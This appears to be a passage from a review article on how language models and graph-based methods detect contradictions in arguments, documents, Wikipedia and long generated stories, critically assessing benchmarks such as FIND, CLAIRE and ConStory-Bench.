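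Cunningham and colleagues later tested large prompted models and the labelling of attack and support, neither of which Feger and colleagues had tested. Experts in EU politics labelled 481 new pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on eight existing datasets, got 21% right, which is worse than guessing at random among three labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no special training, got 74% right. Two experts labelling the same pair agreed 76.6% of the time, so there may not be much room for improvement on these labels.

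The Llama result fits Feger and colleagues' conclusion very well. Sonnet's result suggests that large models don't have the same problem, since Sonnet can't have learned the patterns of a dataset that didn't exist when it was trained. Cunningham and colleagues leave the question open, as 481 pairs is a small test. Pietroń and colleagues' results suggest that large models take a different shortcut by associating certain topics with certain opinions. This would do little harm in a debate where people say the usual things, but it could mislead an overseer when a model argues for something unexpected.

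### What the strengths are worth

Cunningham and colleagues later used argument graphs to check whether AI summaries of parliamentary debates were fair. They built one graph from each debate and one from each summary, gave every proposal a base score of 0.5 and every speaker's argument 0.2, and compared the proposals' final strengths. In one debate, a proposal to continue a programme of better regulation ended at 0.47. In Claude Haiku's summary it ended at 0.89, because the summary kept only one argument against it. Claude Sonnet's summary kept more of the opposition, and the proposal ended at 0.54. Ordinary measures, which compare the wording or meaning of the summary with the original, barely distinguished between the two models. Under Dung-style acceptance, no proposal belonged to any preferred set, so every summary got a perfect score.

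The method may penalize short summaries too heavily, though. In DF-QuAD, each side's combined strength approaches 1 as arguments accumulate, so in a long debate the two sides nearly cancel out and the proposal's strength moves back towards 0.5. With 20 supporters and 10 attackers, each of strength 0.2, a proposal ends at 0.55. A summary that keeps the same ratio, with four supporters and two attackers, gives 0.62. Sonnet's summaries kept the average ratio of arguments for and against almost unchanged, but only about half of the strengths in them were within 0.1 of the originals. Haiku, which built the graphs, had also mislabelled about a third of the 481 test pairs.

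Alfano and colleagues tried to improve the strengths given to relations. They read the probabilities that a model assigns to the words "Attack", "Support" and "Unrelated", whereas the usual method is to ask the model to write down a number. The strength of an attack is the probability of "Attack" minus the other two probabilities, and the strength of support is calculated the same way. If attack has 0.80, support 0.15 and unrelated 0.05, the pair is an attack of strength 0.60. If both results are negative, there is no relation.

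They compared the two methods on ten short debates they had created, using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. With written numbers, 17.8% of attacks were on the speaker's own arguments and 14.9% of supports were for an opponent's. With probabilities, these figures fell to 7.2% and 1.1%. This looks like an improvement, because debaters rarely attack their own arguments or support an opponent's, but no human labels confirmed it. The prompt for the probabilities also named each argument's author, so the model could have guessed many relations from the names. And a strength of 0.60 measures only the model's confidence that there is an attack, not the attack's force.

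They adjusted the strength of each argument in a similar way, raising it if the wording was predictable to the model. This spread the scores out more than written numbers did, but some changes had nothing to do with the evidence for the claim. The score for "Introducing a carbon tax reduces CO2 emissions" fell from 0.9 to 0.70, while the score for the claim that such a tax raises costs for households and firms rose from 0.8 to 0.92.

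The assumption that speakers don't attack their own arguments is reasonable for a staged debate but wrong for finding self-contradictions. When a single model has written all the text, every attack is on its own arguments, so a method that has learned to assign such attacks a low probability will tend to miss them.

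## The view that conflict belongs to whole sets of claims

*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives an example of three claims that conflict only as a set: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot, because the first and third imply that the earth's sky is red. A detector could score every pair correctly and still miss the conflict. Argument frameworks evaluate whole sets of arguments, but they too start from attacks between pairs.

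The three claims about a meeting on Monday or Tuesday conflict in the same way. A detector could test every trio of claims as well as every pair, but this becomes impractical as the number of claims grows. Twenty claims form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, while 1,000 claims form about 166 million trios. Testing trios would also miss conflicts that arise only among four or more claims.

When Huntsman and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the three pairs of flat-earth claims for consistency, it sometimes gave a lower score to the pair about the flat earth and flat planets. GPT-4 once rated this pair 5 out of 10, explaining that the two claims together might imply a red sky. The researchers take this as a sign that pair ratings can expose the hidden conflict. But the two claims are consistent with each other, so the low rating is a mistake that happens to be useful here and would be a false alarm in a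 text that never mentions a blue sky.

### Coherence as a search for the best split

In 1998, the philosopher Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed a way to judge many claims at once. In their coherence graphs, each claim is a node, and a link between two related claims has a positive weight if they fit together and a negative weight if they don't. The task is to split the claims into accepted and rejected sets. A split satisfies a positive link if it puts both claims in the same set, and a negative link if it puts them in different sets. The most coherent split is the one whose satisfied links have the largest total weight, ignoring signs.

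Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, calculates the coherence of a split from the links that it cuts:

coherence = −(sum of the weights of all links between accepted and rejected claims)

This differs from the satisfied weight only by a constant, the total of the positive weights, so both measures pick the same split.

Suppose Alice's doctor has to weigh four claims:

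- A: Alice is allergic to penicillin.
- B: Alice's allergy test last month was negative.
- C: The clinic's records are accurate.
- D: Alice can safely take amoxicillin.

A conflicts with B (−0.8) and D (−1), while B fits with D (+0.6). C fits with both A (+0.3) and B (+0.5), because the clinic recorded both the allergy and the test. These weights are invented. No split satisfies every link, because A and B belong on opposite sides and C can join only one of them. The table lists all eight possible splits.

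| Split | Weights of the links it cuts | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| A / B, C, D | −0.8, +0.3, −1 | 1.5 |
| A, C / B, D | −0.8, −1, +0.5 | 1.3 |
| A, B, C / D | −1, +0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C, D / none | none | 0 |
| A, D / B, C | −0.8, +0.3, +0.6 | −0.1 |
| A, C, D / B | −0.8, +0.5, +0.6 | −0.3 |
| A, B / C, D | +0.3, +0.5, −1, +0.6 | −0.4 |
| A, B, D / C | +0.3, +0.5 | −0.8 |

The best split puts A, the allergy, on one side and B, C and D on the other, which breaks only the weak link between A and C. But the formula doesn't determine which side to accept, because rejecting A and rejecting the other three both score 1.5. The usual solution is to favour the side that contains direct observations. If the doctor has the laboratory's report in front of her, she accepts B, and therefore C and D as well.

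The best split gets harder to find as claims are added, because each one doubles the number of possible splits. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits of *n* claims, which is 524,288 for 20 claims and more than 10²⁹ for 100. A program also can't just place the claims one at a time, since moving one claim affects all its links and may change where its neighbours belong. Computer scientists call this problem MAX-CUT and know of no algorithm that solves every case quickly. Huntsman points out that exact solutions are feasible at useful sizes and that approximations exist for larger ones.

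### Graphs that language models build

For decades, researchers chose nearly all the links and weights by hand. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. The researchers started from random graphs and wrote claims to match, so they knew the right links in advance. For example, "The living room is hot" conflicts with "The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold" and is unrelated to "The kitchen is bright". The models received such claims with symbols in place of the rooms and properties, and had to return all the links with their signs.

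OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini rebuilt sparse graphs, in which most pairs of claims have no link, perfectly half the time. They did worse on dense graphs, in which about three-quarters of the pairs have a link. In the paper's first version, *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, o1-mini averaged an F1 of 90% on sparse graphs and 69% on dense ones. The graphs had 5 to 23 claims. Newer models would presumably do better, but the benchmark can't show how well any model judges ordinary claims, because it tests matters of logic, such as whether a room can be both hot and cold, and most real links between claims don't depend on logic alone.

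Huntsman and Thomas also tested ChatGPT 4 on a real case. In July 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, had to decide whether a plane taking off from an Iranian airfield was an attacking fighter or an airliner. It was an airliner, and the ship shot it down. Thagard built a graph of the decision by hand in 1992, and ChatGPT 4 rated the same 36 pairs of claims. Huntsman and Thomas call its performance superhuman because they prefer its ratings to Thagard's for the four pairs where the two differed most. That is a big conclusion to draw from four pairs that they judged themselves. In two of the four, as Huntsman notes, Thagard had recognised the claims as consistent but treated them as inconsistent for technical reasons.

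Huntsman later applied the method to famous arguments. One model extracts the main claims from a transcript, another builds a graph from them, usually 25 to 50 times, and a program takes the median weights across these graphs and finds the best split of the claims. For the Melian Dialogue, in which Athens demands that the island of Melos submit, the best split put ten of the 12 claims with the side that had made them. One exception was the Athenian claim that hope is risky, which was grouped with the Melian claims. Huntsman connects this with Athens's later brutal conquest of Melos, but it may only mean that the model linked two claims about hope.

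A smaller example, with only five graphs, has a more serious problem. It concerns six claims from the White House meeting between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025. The best split, with a coherence of 1.5, separates three claims in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about agreements that Russia has broken. Huntsman treats one claim, that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and broken agreements, as an established fact, so he accepts the three claims on that side and rejects the others.

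One of the rejected claims is that effective diplomacy requires engaging both Russia and Ukraine. This claim has no negative links, and it has positive links to two of the accepted claims. It is rejected because its links to two other rejected claims are stronger. Accepting it would have lowered the coherence to 0.5. Its rejection therefore does not mean that it conflicts with what we know.

Some of the negative links are also questionable. The model gave very low ratings for consistency between the claim that a ceasefire should come first because it is easier to achieve and the claim that past ceasefires failed. Both can be true. The second is a reason against the first, so the graph represents an attack as a contradiction.

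### Gluing local judgments together

Coherence graphs don't solve the flat-earth problem, because each link joins only two claims. If a model rates the pairs correctly, the graph has no negative links, and the best split accepts all three claims. In *Motivating coherence-driven inference via sheaves*, Huntsman acknowledges that classical graphs have no built-in way to represent such three-way conflicts.

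His proposed remedy, developed with colleagues in the 2024 paper, uses sheaves. In mathematics, a sheaf describes when local pieces of information fit together into a whole. Huntsman and colleagues compare it to cutting up several copies of a picture in different ways. Someone can glue fragments from different copies together as long as they match where they overlap. For claims, each fragment is a small group of claims, together with the combinations of true and false that the group allows. The flat-earth example could use two fragments:

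- The earth is flat, flat planets have red skies, and the earth has a red sky. If the first two are true, so is the third.
- The earth has a red sky, and the earth has a blue sky. At most one is true.

Both fragments involve the claim that the earth has a red sky. If all three original claims are true, the first fragment requires the earth to have a red sky and the second rules it out, so the fragments conflict. A language model would only have to judge small groups of claims, and the mathematics would detect the conflict between the groups. The model would still have to identify the unstated claim about the red sky as relevant, unless it judged the three original claims as one group.

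A sheaf can also give a whole set of claims a graded score, called the consistency radius, which measures how far the fragments are from agreeing. A small radius may come from noise in the model's ratings, while a large one indicates a conflict that can't be resolved.

The 2024 paper proposes this method but tests only the ratings of pairs. The fragments would become weighted rules, such as "these three claims are not all true", and a MaxSAT solver would look for the way of marking claims true or false that satisfies the rules with the most total weight. Huntsman reports that getting language models to write such rules was "very finicky", and that it was easier to ask them several times for an ordinary graph. The work on famous arguments therefore uses pairs, and can miss the conflicts within larger sets of claims that motivated the proposal.

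### Repairing a model's beliefs

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, an earlier system that could handle rules with several claims. REFLEX looks for contradictions among a model's answers and repairs them. The paper counts a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. In the main example, a model believed both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, and was more confident about the spiders.

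REFLEX prompts the model for reasons that would make each answer true, and then for reasons behind those reasons. For the answer that giraffes give live birth, the reasons were that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The system also adds the negation of each statement. It then prompts the model for its confidence in every statement and in every step from reasons to conclusion. The resulting belief graph had over 350 nodes for an average question.

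A MaxSAT solver then searches for the repair with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing a belief or breaking a rule equals the model's confidence in that belief or rule. If the model assigns confidence 0.6 to a belief and 0.9 to a rule that the belief breaks, the solver will drop the belief, other things being equal. In the example, it dropped the belief about spiders, which left the correct answer.

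BeliefBank and ConCoRD had used similar solvers earlier, but people wrote BeliefBank's rules, and ConCoRD took its rules from an NLI classifier. REFLEX gets its rules from the model itself. On three sets of questions, it raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without harming overall accuracy. Some individual answers changed, so the repairs presumably introduced about as many errors as they removed. The model behind REFLEX was small and is now very old, but the result suggests that making a model's answers more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If the model had assigned high confidence to the claims that spiders are rodents and that rodents give live birth, the solver might well have kept the wrong answer that spiders give live birth.

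### When agreement is a bad sign

Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, use graphs to compare a model's separate attempts at the same question. The model writes 20 short chains of reasoning, and GPT-4o breaks each into simple facts, with links showing which facts depend on which. A program then measures the distance in meaning and structure between each pair of graphs. The coherence score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the average distance. The score is 1 if all the graphs are identical and about 0.67 if *d* is 0.5.

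They compared this score with faithfulness, which is how far the model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. To measure faithfulness, they showed the model more and more of a reasoning chain and recorded when it reached its answer. If it got there early, the remaining steps evidently weren't needed. More coherent reasoning tended to be less faithful, with a negative correlation in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

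Revalor and colleagues suggest that models often repeat the same flawed shortcut, so their attempts look coherent. Easy questions could produce the same pattern without any flaw, since a model that knows the answer will reason similarly each time and won't need all the steps. The correlation was weaker for the most capable of the three models, so the score may be less useful for the models that overseers now have to check.

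The researchers also tried choosing the reasoning chain most like the others, rather than the most common answer. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on arithmetic and 9.0 on medical questions. They argue that many of the lost correct answers were lucky guesses. When only one method gave the right answer, its reasoning was sound in an average of 79.5% of cases if that method was choosing the most similar chain, and 57.6% if it was choosing the most common answer.

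### Coherent and false throughout

The main objection to this approach is that a set of claims can fit together perfectly and still be false, as when one mistake is repeated twenty times. Suppose the laboratory mixed up Alice's sample with another patient's, and she really is allergic. Then the test result in her file is wrong, the clinic's records are inaccurate, and amoxicillin isn't safe for her. The doctor who chose the most coherent split accepted three false claims and rejected the only true one.

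Huntsman designed his method to rate consistency regardless of truth. In the prompt, which he published in the slides for *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, he tells the model to give two false but consistent claims the top rating of 10. But he also tells it to give a 0 when one claim is true and the other false, which conflicts with the first instruction because two such claims may be consistent. A model that follows the second instruction will build its own classifications of claims as true or false into the graph.

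Huntsman and colleagues defend the focus on consistency by arguing that language models can't be trustworthy judges of truth. They suggest fixing some well-established facts in advance, so that the accepted claims have to fit reality as well as each other. This helps if somebody has reliable facts to fix, but in Alice's case the apparent fact was the laboratory's report. A repeat test at another laboratory would help more than any change to the weights. If it came back positive, the doctor would reject the first result. The claims would still be split the same way, but she would now accept the allergy and reject the claim that amoxicillin is safe.

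## Can contradictions be found in long documents?

Most of the detectors described so far were given the claims to compare. Somebody checking a hospital file or a company report has to find the conflicting claims first, and there are too many pairs to check them all. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to split 10,000 short passages into 89,300 separate facts, about nine per passage. At that rate, a long report can easily contain 10,000 claims, which form about 50 million pairs. A detector that took a tenth of a second per pair would need 58 days. If it wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

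Two contradictory claims may also be many pages apart, and the heading or date needed to interpret one of them may be elsewhere in the document. Documents are easier to check than conversations in one way, because a document normally presents all its claims as true at once, whereas speakers can change their minds.

### Narrowing the search

The oldest approach is to score pairs of sentences and combine the scores. *SUMMAC* used it to fix a weakness in NLI classifiers, which had been trained on single sentences and did poorly at comparing a summary with a whole document. The approach works well for summaries because there are few pairs to score. A five-sentence summary and a 40-sentence article form only 200 pairs.

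Checking a document against itself is harder. A document of 38 sentences has 703 pairs of sentences. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of pairs, and the program reports a contradiction if any pair is flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance that a consistent document passes is 0.99⁷⁰³, or less than 0.1%.

Another approach is to discard most of the candidates with a filter that takes little compute, then run a more compute-intensive judge on the rest. Semnani and colleagues used a simple search, followed by a quick check with a language model, to narrow their 89,300 facts to 1,880 that might conflict with something else in Wikipedia. The filter can let false alarms through because the judge will reject them, but any contradiction the filter discards will be missed.

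Retrieval narrows the search by fetching only the passages closest in meaning to each claim. With 20 passages per claim, 10,000 claims need 200,000 comparisons, instead of the 50 million needed to compare every pair of claims. But the closest passages usually agree with the claim, and a passage that conflicts with it may use quite different words. Semnani and colleagues added a second model that reordered the search results by relevance, which raised the AUROC of their detectors by two to three percentage points.

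The simplest method is to give a language model the whole text and ask what is inconsistent. The model then has the headings and dates and can in principle detect a conflict among any number of claims. But nothing directs it to the few sentences that matter.

### The first tests on whole documents

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) was an early test of this method. GPT-4 wrote a contradictory statement for each of 449 news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages, and people checked the results. Another 442 documents had no contradiction. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a document contradicted itself, it answered yes for only 8% of those that did. When they told it that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, the planted statement was among them 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice.

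People also did poorly at finding contradictions. Given a sample of 150 documents, half of them contradictory, readers had to decide whether each one contained a contradiction and point to it. They succeeded on 27% of the contradictory documents, and GPT-4 succeeded on 35%.

GPT-4 found contradictions more often when their two halves were farther apart. The five sentences it picked included the planted one in 89% of documents where the halves were more than four sentences apart, 63% where they were closer, and 51% where they were in the same sentence. Li, Raheja and Kumar suspect that the type of contradiction mattered more than distance. GPT-4 found 88% of those about numbers but only 50% of those about emotions, which were common in stories. Document length made no clear difference, but the longest documents were only about four pages (2,200 tokens).

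A detector can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In one version of the test, Meta's LLaMA 2 flagged nearly every document as contradictory, whether or not it was. It identified the planted sentence in only 14.5% of the contradictory documents it flagged. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore argue for scoring the evidence as well as the verdict. They calculate both precision and recall for the sentences a detector returns, because a detector that returned the entire document would have perfect recall.

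They also propose a method called redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document is inconsistent and, if so, which sentences show it.
2. Delete those sentences and ask again.
3. Repeat until the model finds nothing more.
4. Show the model everything it found and ask which sentences are truly inconsistent.

With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, this prompting method located the evidence better than others did, but it was no better at deciding whether a document was inconsistent. In the version that worked best, the last step has to return at least one sentence, so it can't correct an earlier mistaken judgment that the document is inconsistent. Deleting sentences could also hide conflicts. If a report gives three different figures for the same quantity and the model finds only two of them, deleting those two leaves a single figure and no visible conflict.

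### Planted errors in long reports

Tests on four-page documents are weak evidence about the reports and filings that people most want to check. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIND, a benchmark of 500 professional documents and nonfiction books, 375 of them for testing. The median length is 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each document, and each inconsistency took about two hours to create and review.

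More than half of the inconsistencies in the test set are numerical. For example, one table lists five groups of pupils that add up to 5,208 but gives the total as 5,155. Any five of these six numbers could be right together, so a detector that compares claims two at a time can't find the error. Others are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table. A few aren't contradictions between claims. For example, one company filing counts revenue due in more than a year as a short-term liability, which breaks accounting rules.

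The models had to list every inconsistency they could find, with the relevant passages and an explanation. An LLM judge then decided whether the list included the inconsistency planted in the document. Its decisions agreed almost perfectly with human judgments on a sample of 200 answers (a kappa of 0.96). GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%.

Kensho, the S&P Global company behind FIND, later tested newer models in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). The table shows the percentage of planted inconsistencies that three OpenAI models found.

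| Type of document | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87 | 85 | 92 |
| Analyses of planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67 | 72 | 83 |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73 | 69 | 84 |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 52 | 61 | 63 |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43 | 49 | 60 |
| Average | 63,000 | 64 | 67 | 76 |

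GPT-5.5 found 76% of the inconsistencies, up from less than two thirds for GPT-5. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current ones probably find more.

Scores are lower on the longest documents. Lovering and colleagues estimate that the two best models in their original test lost 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens, after controlling for the document's source and the type of inconsistency. This is a correlation, and longer documents may also be more complicated. The models could have written more than they did, so a lack of space doesn't explain the inconsistencies they missed.

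The benchmark may be slightly too easy, because the experts tended to plant errors early in the documents. The relevant passages are on average 30% of the way through, and Kensho reports that models still miss passages that appear late.

### Errors that nobody planted

The researchers found that many of the inconsistencies the models reported were real and had been in the documents all along, although the models had at first seemed to be failing the test. FIND therefore asks for a list, because a model that could give only one answer might name a genuine error that the document's authors had overlooked, and the judge would mark it wrong.

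A list of planted inconsistencies is enough to measure recall but not precision, because a detector may also find real inconsistencies that aren't on the list. GPT-5 reported an average of 3.2 inconsistencies per document, and its precision is about 20% if only the planted ones count as correct. Lovering and colleagues had experts check the other reports on a sample of 25 documents from each source, and the experts judged 52.5% of those reports to be real inconsistencies. Counting these as correct too raises the precision to just over 60%.

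The researchers also ran GPT-5 on 50 papers in computational linguistics and judged 136 of its 196 suggestions to be inconsistencies that the authors had missed. None of these inconsistencies changed a paper's conclusions.

These judgments are less certain than the percentages make them look. Two financial experts who graded the same reports as real, not real or unsure agreed on only 58.8% of them (kappa 0.31). Agreement was only slightly better on the research papers (kappa 0.38). The graders settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of experts might have reached different answers. Graders presumably disagreed partly because many reports concern near-inconsistencies. The experts considered two-thirds of GPT-5's reports of unplanted problems in the main benchmark useful, including some that pointed out confusing or ambiguous passages rather than strict conflicts.

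Recall on planted errors may also be a poor guide to recall on natural ones. Lovering and colleagues collected 25 papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version, and GPT-5 found 12 of the inconsistencies in the earlier versions. They also collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had noticed errors, mostly wrong sums in long tables. Even the best models found only 7% to 11% of these errors. Each error involved an average of 19 passages, compared with five in FIND, so a model had to add many numbers correctly before it could detect a conflict.

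According to Kensho's web page for the project, *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), the researchers also tried models on late drafts of their own paper, and the models found several inconsistencies. In one table, a model was listed as taking six hours to process 420 documents at 2.1 minutes each, which would take almost 15 hours. After several runs with several models, the researchers still found a table with its columns in the wrong order that every model had missed.

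FIND also leaves out errors in charts. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The most common kinds were mismatches between a figure and the text, and conflicts within a single figure. A detector that reads only the text can't find either kind.

### Conflicts between documents

A model can read a whole report at once, but not a whole encyclopedia. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, an AI agent that searches Wikipedia for conflicts between articles. It starts from a single fact and retrieves passages about the same subject. After reading them, it can search again, look up which of several people or places a name refers to, or ask a language model to explain a technical term. It repeats this for up to ten steps. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that something in Wikipedia contradicts the fact,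 and shows a person the evidence.

One Wikipedia article dates a French nobleman's title to 1515, but a table elsewhere puts its creation 23 years earlier. An ordinary fact-checking program can stop once it finds a page that supports the 1515 date, whereas CLAIRE has to keep looking for a page that contradicts it. One conflicting passage is enough to show that a fact is inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. A search can never rule out such a passage, so the label "consistent" means only that nobody found a conflict in the passages they checked.

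Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension that highlighted suspicious claims. Each spent half an hour on one article with the extension and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The study also used articles known to contain several inconsistencies, so it doesn't show how much time editors would waste on false alarms in articles with fewer.

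To estimate how common conflicts are, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call this rate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts. Extrapolated to the whole encyclopedia, the rate implies tens of millions of inconsistent facts. The number of separate errors must be smaller, though, because every conflict involves at least two facts and one wrong date can conflict with many pages. Many of the errors are minor. In a dataset of inconsistent facts that the researchers collected with CLAIRE's help, 23% involved numbers that differed by one, often years.

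That dataset, WikiCollide, suggests how many inconsistencies a filter can miss. It came from the 1,880 facts that survived the search described earlier. Annotators discarded about half because the extracted fact didn't match its source, and found 331 inconsistent facts among the rest. If 3.3% of the original 89,300 facts were inconsistent, that would be almost 3,000. The articles the facts came from may contain fewer errors because volunteers watch them closely, but the filter probably also missed a great many inconsistent facts.

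On the test half of WikiCollide, the CLAIRE agent reached an AUROC of 75.1%. A simpler system that retrieved 20 passages and made one judgment reached 73.0%, and one that compared the fact with each passage separately reached 72.2%. CLAIRE's extra searching therefore improved the score only slightly, even though the annotators had used its findings to help choose the labels. All three systems used GPT-4o, and current models would presumably score higher.

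The false alarms show why conflicts between documents are harder to judge than conflicts within one. A name normally refers to the same person within a document but may refer to different people across documents, and all three systems often confused people or things that shared a name. They also treated rounded figures as contradictions, compared facts from different periods, and mistook a Japanese album's original title and its translation for competing titles. CLAIRE sometimes also confused beliefs with facts. "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" can both be true, even though Alice is wrong about Earth's shape.

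Conflicts between documents are a particular problem for AI assistants that retrieve documents and answer from them. Researchers often test these systems on questions whose answers come from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have only one answer each, and 7.3% of the claims that another dataset, FEVEROUS, labels as supported by Wikipedia. In these cases, whether an assistant appears to be right depends on which page it retrieves.

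Retrieving both conflicting pages may not help. Lovering and colleagues cite several studies in which models answered less accurately when the retrieved documents conflicted, and suggest that the models may not have noticed the conflict. A detector that compares the retrieved passages could warn the user, but only if the search returned both sides.

### Long stories that models write

Models also write long documents, and fiction is a convenient test of whether they contradict themselves because a story establishes its own facts. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that mostly ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, looks for 19 kinds of error, such as a character whose eyes change colour or a journey that takes two different lengths of time. It extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs,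 and then quotes the evidence for each contradiction.

A longer story has more room for errors, so the benchmark reports an error density, averaged over all of a model's stories:

error density = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

Comparing errors per story can be misleading when story lengths differ. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241. GPT-5 therefore had 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, while GPT-4o had 0.711. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and the worst model tested had 3.664.

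The contradicting passage typically came well after the fact it contradicted. For errors about dates or geography, the average gap was about 30% of the story's length. In stories by two Qwen models, the passages with errors also had 12% to 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning the model's next-word predictions were less certain. A program might therefore save computation by sending only the high-entropy passages to a judge.

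To test the judge, Li, Guo and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted. Two professional novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they are very unlikely to have read carefully, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well people can find errors. Because the judge missed 45% of the planted errors, its error densities for real stories are probably too low.

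Dividing the number of errors by length is fair only if the judge finds the same proportion of errors in long stories as in short ones. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that it doesn't. They had an AI agent write stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words from the same 20 prompts, and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to list the contradictions in each complete story. It reported an average of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story, so the error density fell by about half between the shortest and longest stories, from 1.78 to 0.91 per 10,000 words. A model could therefore improve its score on this measure by writing longer stories.

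ConStory-Bench's released code makes the problem worse. According to Wan and Chen, the code counts how many of the 19 kinds of error appear in a story, not how many contradictions it contains. A story of 100,000 words therefore can't have a density above 1.9, however often it contradicts itself.

One way to compare stories of different lengths is to have the judge check the same amount of text in each. A marker goes before roughly the last 10,000 words, and the judge is asked to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting statements comes after the marker. The judge can still use everything before the marker as evidence. By this measure, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried forward only a summary of earlier chapters, the contradiction density of its stories rose from 9.2 at 10,000 words to 11.8 at 100,000. When the model kept a structured record of its characters, past events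 and unresolved plot threads, the density was 6.4 at 10,000 words and 7.2 at 100,000.

This method still relies on the judge to connect a late passage with something tens of thousands of words earlier. To test that, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of explicitly contradictory statements at different distances. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected all 120, including pairs about 101,000 words apart. A weaker judge had found 93% of planted contradictions in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in longer ones. Distance therefore didn't stop the stronger judge from finding obvious contradictions, though it failed to list all the contradictions in a very long text. Because the planted contradictions were conspicuous, subtle ones may still be harder to find at a distance.

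In the same test, Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of consistent statements. The judge falsely reported some kind of error for 79% of them, mostly because the inserted text changed the story's style. It also reported each real contradiction under an average of about four kinds of error, so its total error count can exceed the number of actual mistakes.

Even the wording of the instructions has a large effect. On 20 stories of about 10,000 words, Wan and Chen ran their modified instructions once without a marker and once with every chapter marked for checking. Marking the chapters nearly tripled the number of reports without making them noticeably less accurate. The share of confirmed errors that the judge found rose from about 38% to 91%. This effect helps explain why GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had a density of 5.4 on prompts from the same benchmark, almost 50 times GPT-5's score, even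 when Wan and Chen counted kinds of error as the released code does. The newer model surely isn't 50 times less consistent. The two scores came from different judges with different instructions, so we can't use them to tell which model writes more consistent stories.

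## When does a changed statement in a conversation count as a contradiction?

A speaker in a conversation can have good reasons to say something different later. Suppose an AI assistant tells Alice "Your appointment is on Tuesday" and, a few messages later, "Your appointment is on Thursday". Several things could have happened in between:

- The assistant noticed that it had misread the calendar, and corrected itself.
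- The clinic moved the appointment, and the assistant read the clinic's message.
- Alice told the assistant to move the appointment to Thursday.
- Alice wanted to practise a phone call, and the assistant began playing a receptionist with an imaginary diary.
- Nothing happened, and the assistant contradicted itself.

Only the last change is a fault. If the clinic or Alice moved the appointment, the two claims don't conflict, because each was true when the assistant made it. If the assistant corrected itself, the claims conflict, but it has withdrawn the first one. An NLI classifier that receives only the two sentences has to give them the same label in all five cases.

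In speech, a correction can come in the middle of a sentence. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested voice assistants on requests like "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six". Someone typing would have deleted "four" before sending, but a voice assistant receives both numbers and has to work out that only the second counts.

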